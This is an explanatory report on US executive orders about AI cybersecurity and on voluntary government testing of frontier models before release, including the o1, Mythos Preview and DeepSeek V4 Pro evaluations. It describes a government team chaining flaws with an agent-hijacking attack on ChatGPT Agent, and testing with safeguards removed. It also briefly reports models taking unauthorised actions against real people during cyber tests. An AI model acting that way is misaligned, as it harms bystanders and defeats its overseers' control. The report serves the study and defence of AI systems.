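# Executive orders on AI cybersecurity and repeatable government testing of AI models before release

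## What an executive order can do, and what testing before release involves

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Since 2023 presidents have used such orders to address the risk that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, could help people break into computer systems. One response is pre-release evaluation, which means testing what a model can do before it is generally available. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other outside organisations receive it. Weeks later OpenAI said it was working with the administration on that framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

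How much such a process can achieve depends partly on the law behind executive orders and partly on how testers measure a model.

### How an order is made

President John F. Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), as amended, sets out the formal process for preparing an executive order. The agency that wants an order sends a draft to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and coordinates their policies. The agency includes a letter explaining the draft's purpose, effect and relation to existing law. If the director approves, the draft goes to the Attorney General, who checks "both form and legality". The Office of the Federal Register then checks for clerical errors and sends the text to the president. If OMB or the Attorney General objects, the draft can still go to the president, but the reasons for the objection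 must go with it.

The process is messier in practice. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, drafting starts when the president asks an official for a draft, or when an agency wants a policy that other agencies must follow but has no power to bind them itself. OMB circulates the text to the agencies with an interest in it, and agreeing on the wording commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel carry out the Attorney General's review. The White House staff secretary makes sure that the president's own advisers agree, then sends the president the final text with a memo on any remaining disputes.

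A president can skip this procedure. Richards notes that presidents have issued important orders without it, with no legal consequences. One scholar suggests that the White House is more likely to skip it when the subject is politically sensitive or officials fear a leak. So a signed order on AI doesn't prove that the agencies with the relevant expertise commented on it.

The last step is publication in the Federal Register, which always comes at least a day after the signature because the White House can deliver a document only after the president has signed it. The June order appeared on 5 June. A statute requires publication of executive orders, but it exempts those that take effect only against federal agencies and their staff. A president may also avoid the requirement by calling an instruction a memorandum.

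### What an order can compel

Agencies follow an executive order because the president directs the executive branch. But to bind a private company, the president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress. On domestic matters, that authority nearly always comes from Congress.

The leading case dates from 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts now mostly use the reasoning in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which Richards sets out. The president's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action and weakest where the action goes against what Congress wants. Where Congress has said nothing,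 the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on events. An order requiring developers to hand over their models for testing, without a statute authorising it, would probably fall in this middle category, or in the weakest one if a court found that Congress had already chosen another approach.

A president can look for an existing statute to rely on, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials and services. A legal analysis in Lawfare concluded that the Act is unlikely to be a stable basis for mandatory vetting of AI models. It also dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, because using them would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject. Export-control law grants a separate power to control who abroad may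 receive a technology. As of July 2026, laws that would require testing before release were still only proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The wording of the June order fits these limits. Trump cited the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as his authority, but no particular statute. Agencies "shall" design a framework that developers "would be able to" use. Under a separate clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to force a review to end on the thirtieth day. Courts can strike down an agency's action under an order if the action conflicts with a statute, but a company has little to challenge in a purely voluntary arrangement.

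A later president can also revoke an order simply by signing another, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's main order on AI. Unless Congress provides new money, agencies must carry out an order with the funds they already have.

The government can still influence companies without a statute compelling them, most obviously as a customer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists an agreement between its AI testing centre and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluation of AI during procurement. A purchasing agency can make testing a condition of sale, and a developer that refuses can still release the model but loses the contract. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), pointed out that the June order does not specify what happens to companies that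 don't participate, which leaves agencies room to create incentives, and that voluntary standards may later become procurement requirements.

Developers may also face informal pressure to accept testing. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the firm Fenwick, concludes that a developer who declines faces commercial and reputational consequences but no legal ones. That is right about the text of the order, but developers may not treat testing as wholly optional after seeing the government act against a competitor. By early July 2026, the administration had required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how this might affect other companies' compliance.

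### The offices involved

The June order divides the work among several agencies and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Six offices regularly take part when the government tests models or decides what to do with the results.

| Office | What it does | Part in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers electronic intelligence and protects the most sensitive government systems; belongs to the Defense Department | Its director decides which models pass the threshold for review |
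| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure; belongs to Homeland Security | Helps design the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House | Advises on the threshold and the framework |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on science and technology | The president's science adviser, who normally heads it, advises on the threshold and the framework |
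| NIST | Develops measurement methods and voluntary standards; belongs to the Commerce Department | Its director advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers; belongs to NIST | No named role |

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its web page now uses the name NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre publishes test reports on AI models and, according to that page, leads unclassified evaluations. But the June order calls for a classified benchmark, and it has the NSA's director, not the centre, decide the threshold at which a model is dangerous enough for review.

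### An evaluation, step by step

Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, has described one cyber evaluation in some detail in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners.

Testing begins when the developer gives the testers access to the model, usually through a connection to the developer's servers. The two sides agree on which version the testers will get and whether its safeguards will be on. If a model refuses to help with an attack, the testers learn little about whether it could carry one out. The British institute and CAISI therefore tested American models with their safeguards disabled when comparing them with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

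The testers then place the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The institute directed Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and capped each attempt on a simulated network at 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). The model's performance was still improving when it reached the cap, and the institute expects that a larger budget would have improved it further. A low score can therefore reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did too little to bring out the most a model can do.

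There were two kinds of tasks. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test single skills, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

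Scoring these tasks is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It failed to complete a second network built around industrial equipment, but the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure because the model got stuck in the office part of the network.

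The British institute then compared the score with those of earlier models, which shows progress but sets no limit. The June order instead calls for a threshold of hacking ability. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners who may use it early. Because the benchmarking process is classified, a developer may not be able to predict whether its model will reach the threshold, but it can ask the government for a determination during development.

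The testers then write a report, which should state what the tests could not establish. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, and that the tests cannot show whether it could break into well-defended ones. The institute published these findings. Under the June order, agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish any.

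The last step is deciding whether to release, restrict or hold back the model. Whoever decides must weigh how much the model would help attackers against how much it would help defenders, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so the score alone does not determine the decision. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer still makes that decision.

### A repeatable process and a reproducible result

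In January 2026 NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on one common type of AI evaluation. In it, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Measurement science has long had precise terms for this problem. The usual definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement.

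JCGM defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the same operators measure the same or a similar object several times over a short period, with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place. The British institute's ten attempts with Mythos Preview come close to this. Even so, the model succeeded three times and failed seven. A reproducibility condition involves different places, operators and measuring systems, and a specification should list, as far as practical, what changed and what stayed the same. *Measurement reproducibility* is how closely the different teams' results agree under those conditions.

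Repeating a test on "the same object" means testing the same version of an AI model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version completed it in 3 of 10. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size with so few attempts, but the later version also completed the industrial network simulation, so the improvement is probably real. A tester who recorded only the model's name could not explain why the two results differed.

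Both of JCGM's terms describe results. When a company or an official calls a process repeatable, they mean that the review around the test follows the same stated steps, criteria and time limits for every model. A government can have such a process without reproducible results. Suppose an agency gives every developer the same 30 days and the same threshold of five successful attempts out of ten on a simulated network, but its testers improvise their prompts and keep no record of the harness. They get three successes from a model and clear it. A second team with better tools gets seven from the same model, which would put it over the threshold.

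A test result can also be reproducible when the review process is unpredictable. Suppose the agency records the model version, prompts, harness and token limit, and a university team following the same written method on its own machines gets almost the same score. But the agency tested this model only because an official telephoned the developer, and it set no deadline for the review and no score that would end it. The next developer still cannot tell whether it will face a review or how long one would last.

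## The orders of 2023 to 2025

Calls for repeatable testing of AI predate the June order. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called in its statement of policy for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Section 4.2, which bound developers, required much less. Companies building the most powerful models had to tell the government what they were building and what their own tests had found, but they did not need its approval to train or release a model. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

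### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that are, or could easily be made, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that automatically finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

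A company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need) and how it protected them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws by attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave, and what it had done to meet its safety goals.

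The red-team tests were meant to follow guidance from NIST, which had 270 days to write it. Until NIST issued it, companies had to disclose the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain subjects, including biological weapons, self-replication, and finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

Section 4.2 required companies to disclose the results of "any" such tests, so a company that had run none had nothing to disclose and did not have to run any. Companies that did test could choose their own prompts, harness and computing budget. If one developer reported a higher hacking score than another, officials could not easily tell whether its model was more dangerous or its testing was more thorough.

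The order's definition was also hard to apply to a model that did not exist yet, since nobody could test its abilities. So Biden added a threshold based on computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

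Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, including their location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training takes longer because the machines never run at their theoretical maximum.

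### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already used this power to survey defence suppliers.

The bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence companies to use. It added that the government also needed to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

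That last reason concerns what an attacker could do with a model, so it is the furthest from an ordinary industry survey, which covers what American firms can supply. The bureau connected the two by arguing that test results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger. This is a plausible reading of the Act, though a court might have found it strained.

Even on a generous reading, the provision the bureau relied on only allowed it to gather information. The provision covers reports, records, testimony and inspections, and does not mention requiring permission to release a product. A government lawyer might try to argue that the power to inspect a company's "property" extends to testing its model, but the bureau did not propose to do that.

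### The 2024 proposal

Commerce began with a single mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called the survey a pilot.

The proposal of September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly. A company would email the bureau if it was training a model above the 10^26 threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer follow-up questions, though the seven-day deadline could be extended. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for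 seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

Under the proposed rule, a developer planning to start a large training run in September 2025 would have notified the bureau by 15 April and answered the first questions in the following weeks. The government would have learned about the run, and about the developer's security, months before training began. But the rule did not require the developer to file results from testing the finished model before releasing it, so a company could finish, test and release a model between two quarterly filing dates.

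The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. The threshold for models was then higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

The Act prohibits publication of the information in these reports unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. An independent researcher therefore could not have used a company's report to repeat its tests.

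The proposal came close to a repeatable process in that it had a numerical trigger, fixed filing dates and time limits for replies. However, it did not end in a decision, because the bureau could keep asking questions but could not clear a model for release or hold one back.

### What survived the revocation

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 and had not finalised the rule when Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation in general, and AI appears in the document only in the title of Executive Order 14110.

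Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump therefore issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", or propose doing so.

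The instruction to impose the reporting duty was now gone, but the law that authorized it remained, so Commerce could in principle have sent out another survey under the Defense Production Act. That option has become less certain because Congress extended the Act in December 2025 only until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, but the power to collect information will expire with the rest. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the expiring powers to 2031. The Senate had no matching bill when the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) appeared in August. A president who wants to revive the reporting duty after September will therefore need Congress to renew the Act.

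The government's testing institute survived as well. Its work with developers was voluntary, so it did not depend on the reporting duty. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) still listed among its duties voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

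### The cybersecurity orders of 2025

Four days before he left office, Biden signed one more order with a section on AI, Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025). It was a broad cybersecurity order, and its AI section was mostly about using AI to defend computer systems and making AI itself more secure. Trump kept the order but rewrote parts of it on 6 June 2025, replacing the whole AI section with a shorter one, through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025).

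| Task in the AI section of Order 14144 | After Order 14306 |
|---|---|
| Pilot programme using AI to defend energy infrastructure | Removed |
| Defense Department programme using advanced AI models for cyber defence | Removed |
| Priority funding for new labelled datasets for cyber defence research | Removed |
| Access to existing datasets for academic researchers | Kept, with a deadline of 1 November 2025 |
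| Priority research on AI-written code, secure AI design, incidents involving AI, and how people and AI can work together on cyber defence | Removed |
| Handling of flaws and security breaches in AI software through agencies' existing procedures | Kept, with a deadline of 1 November 2025 and more White House offices involved |

Trump signed the replacement on 6 June 2025, nine days before Biden's deadline for the last four tasks in the table. The Defense Department had until October to set up its programme. An agency could still do the cut work under its other powers, but this order no longer required it.

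Trump also cut a sentence saying that the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI", despite his policy of AI dominance. He kept the statement that AI could transform cyber defence by finding vulnerabilities quickly. The June 2026 order returned to that idea with its clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

Neither version of the AI section required developers to test models before release or report them to the government, so neither replaced the reporting duty that Trump had revoked in January.

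### The case for and against a computing threshold

In January 2025 the Biden administration reused Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations in an export rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes. The rule would require a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Officials would refuse applications by default. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

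The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer can calculate whether a model will exceed it before training begins. For a standard model, a common rule of thumb is that the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The developer has to plan these quantities anyway to buy or rent the machines.

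Officials can also check the figure by comparing it with the size of the cluster and the length of the run. Two people with the same records should arrive at nearly the same answer, which is hard to achieve with a hacking test that depends on the testers' skill. With a computing threshold, a small company that can't afford anything close to 10^26 operations also knows that it doesn't have to report.

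The wording still leaves some room for argument about what to count. Biden's order referred to the computing power used to train a model, while the 2024 proposal referred to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it a few months later. Together the two runs exceed the threshold, though neither does alone, and the bureau would have had to decide whether to treat them as one.

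Careful drafting could fix that. The more serious objection is that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, and to hacking ability in particular. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the threshold "a proxy for a model's capabilities", but it can cover models that can't hack and miss models that can. A developer could spend 10^26 operations on a video-generation model that is useless for breaking into a network. Another could train a much smaller model on examples of successful attacks, or on the outputs of a larger model that is already good at hacking, and stay well below the threshold.

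Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialised model might still be dangerous. It set no such lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code.

The threshold also leaves out computing power used after training. Claude Mythos Preview's performance, for example, was still improving when the model reached the British institute's token limit. An attacker who can pay for more attempts or build a better harness gets better results from the same model, without adding to the computing power used to train it.

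A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed it, including some that pose little danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model may fall below it. Biden's order required Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which helps keep the threshold current but would not make it a good measure of hacking ability.

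How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Under the reporting duty, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had to do some paperwork, while under the export rule it could have lost a foreign customer. The worse mistake in both cases is to miss a small model that is good at hacking. A computing threshold therefore works best as an early warning that helps officials decide whom to question before training starts. The June order instead uses a threshold of hacking ability, which is much closer to the danger but can't be applied until there is a model to test.

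## Government testing by agreement with developers

To measure an unreleased model's hacking ability, officials need the developer to share the model. No US law requires this, so the US government has relied on voluntary agreements with developers since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works by agreement. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

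### What the developers agreed to

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*. The institute would also do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company would face no legal penalty for withholding a model.

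Both agreements remained in effect after the change of president. In May 2026 a spokesperson said they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department had renegotiated them to fit its secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI policy document.

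On 5 May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. CAISI would test their models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. The department later deleted the announcement from its website without explanation, as Reuters first reported. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended, since CAISI was still operating.

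Under the agreement Microsoft describes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will work on "more systematic and reproducible approaches to evaluation", including shared datasets and workflows. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI on the same day, covering dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The British government also has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with UK AISI.

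Neither NIST's 2024 announcement nor Microsoft's 2026 announcement sets a time limit for testing, a passing score, or a way for developers to dispute findings. The agreements give the government access to models but do not specify most of what this report's definition of a repeatable process requires.

A model's refusals can come from its own training or from separate filters around it, and a developer can remove either before handing the model over for a test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports hacking scores for versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off. These versions kept the refusals trained into them, so the scores may still slightly understate the models' hacking ability.

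In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI deeper access to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed, and prototypes of unreleased safeguards. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally ban their accounts. Real attackers lack this access, but it let the testers find weak points faster. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August.

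Developers get access to government expertise in return. Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge that only government institutes and the agencies they work with have. But the arrangement is also fragile on the government's side. CAISI's duties, including managing these agreements, are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026, so a future Commerce Secretary could drop them. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in 2026. It also lost two directors in 2026, one of them after four days.

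CAISI says it has done more than 40 evaluations. These were not necessarily all reviews of models before release, since the agreements also provide for tests after release, and CAISI also tests Chinese models that it can download without permission. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a handful of evaluations of named models.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) summarizes a test by the American and British AI safety institutes. The institutes had access to o1 for a limited period in late 2024 and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December. They published the summary two weeks later, along with a full technical report.

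Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Staff began with a set of practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed problems in their prompts or software that were limiting the model's performance. They then ran the full tests, fixed the additional bugs they found and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, and without the repairs the scores would partly have measured those faults.

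To test hacking ability, the American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. The test harness sent the model a description of the task and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the harness ran it in an isolated environment and returned the output. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag or had sent 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge.

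o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in its ten attempts, or 18 of the 40. The best of the comparison models, which were two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 35%. On average, a single attempt by o1 succeeded 35% of the time, against 30% for the best comparison model.

o1 was clearly ahead on these 40 challenges, solving every one that any other model solved plus three on cryptography that none of them did. But its ten-point lead might not hold on a different 40. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives a formula for the standard error, which measures how much a score might change with a different selection of tasks. For a score of 45% on 40 challenges, this is about 8 percentage points. The error bars also don't account for changes in the harness, which the institutes acknowledged could affect the results.

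The British team used 47 challenges. At the easiest level, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model scored 90%. At the next level, o1 scored 36% according to the summary but 46% according to the introduction to the technical report, which would put it level with the best comparison model. Outsiders can't rerun the test to find out which figure is right, because 32 of the challenges are private.

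The American hacking test is much easier to check. The challenges are public, and the technical report gives the message limit, the sampling settings and the exact release of each comparison model. A university team could repeat most of the work. It would still have to reproduce the American institute's changes to Cybench's code, and it could not get the version of o1 that the institutes tested, which lacked some of the safeguards in the public release. Less of the biology testing can be checked, because UK AISI did not publish its findings.

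Experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the American hacking test by reading transcripts of the models' attempts, so both agencies were involved in testing models eighteen months before the June order gave them formal roles. The o1 test could not have blocked the model's release, because the institutes set no score at which OpenAI should have held it back. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

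### Finding and fixing flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI also looks for security flaws in finished products. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they attacked it after its release.

CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself and got past those protections about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

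That account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked, but it is still good evidence that a small government team can find serious problems that a developer has missed. It also shows a weakness in any review that ends at launch, because CAISI seems to have found these flaws only after the product was public. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before release.

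However, this kind of testing is hard to standardise. It depends on the ingenuity of particular people, who in this case had to chain several weaknesses together. It doesn't produce a score for comparing products, and once the developer has fixed a flaw, outsiders can't confirm how serious it was.

### Repeating the Mythos Preview test

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was far more demanding than the American test of o1. The American team stopped o1 after 100 messages, while UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at its hardest capture-the-flag challenges and averaged the results of five attempts.

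The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts on the simulated company network. These attempts each had an even larger budget and were expensive, but ten is still so few that the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Some of the older models in the comparison had only five attempts at the full budget. The AI Security Institute published each model's number of attempts and the gap between its best and worst runs, so readers can judge how reliable the averages are.

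Outsiders could check little else in April because few of them could use the model, though the institute had described its simulated network in a separate paper. Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported in June.

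Figures that CAISI published in July suggest that both sides were partly right. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, scoring 57.2% against 40.7%. That benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Both benchmarks are public, so these results are easier to check than the British ones, at least for anyone with access to the models. The results also show how much an agency's choice of benchmark could matter to a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

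When the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they kept the same simulated network, token limit and number of attempts, so readers can compare its results directly with those of other models. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the whole attack once, according to NIST. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April, and by July the leading American models averaged 28.5. The test is becoming too easy, though, as four publicly released closed models had completed it by then.

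Test conditions may also be hard to keep constant. During the British institute's cyber tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute announced in August that it had changed its protocols as a result. If the new protocols restrict what a model can do during a test, scores from before and after the change will not be strictly comparable.

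### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Outsiders can most easily check evaluations of open-weight models, because anyone can download the same model. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models released only about two months before it.

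CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To make sure that nothing was wrong with this setup, the centre first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. It had also committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. Six of the nine show where the gap came from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
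|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

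DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and almost matched it on this science benchmark, but it was far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. A developer that reported mainly its model's stronger subjects would show a much smaller gap without misstating any results.

To turn the scores into a single number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a level of ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

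p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 more points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four. CAISI got the figure of eight months by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with those of earlier American models.

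The answer depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, although it used three benchmarks for mathematics and only one for hacking. It also ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score with the same statistical method. Both choices are defensible, but someone who cared only about hacking would want more evidence than a partial run of one benchmark.

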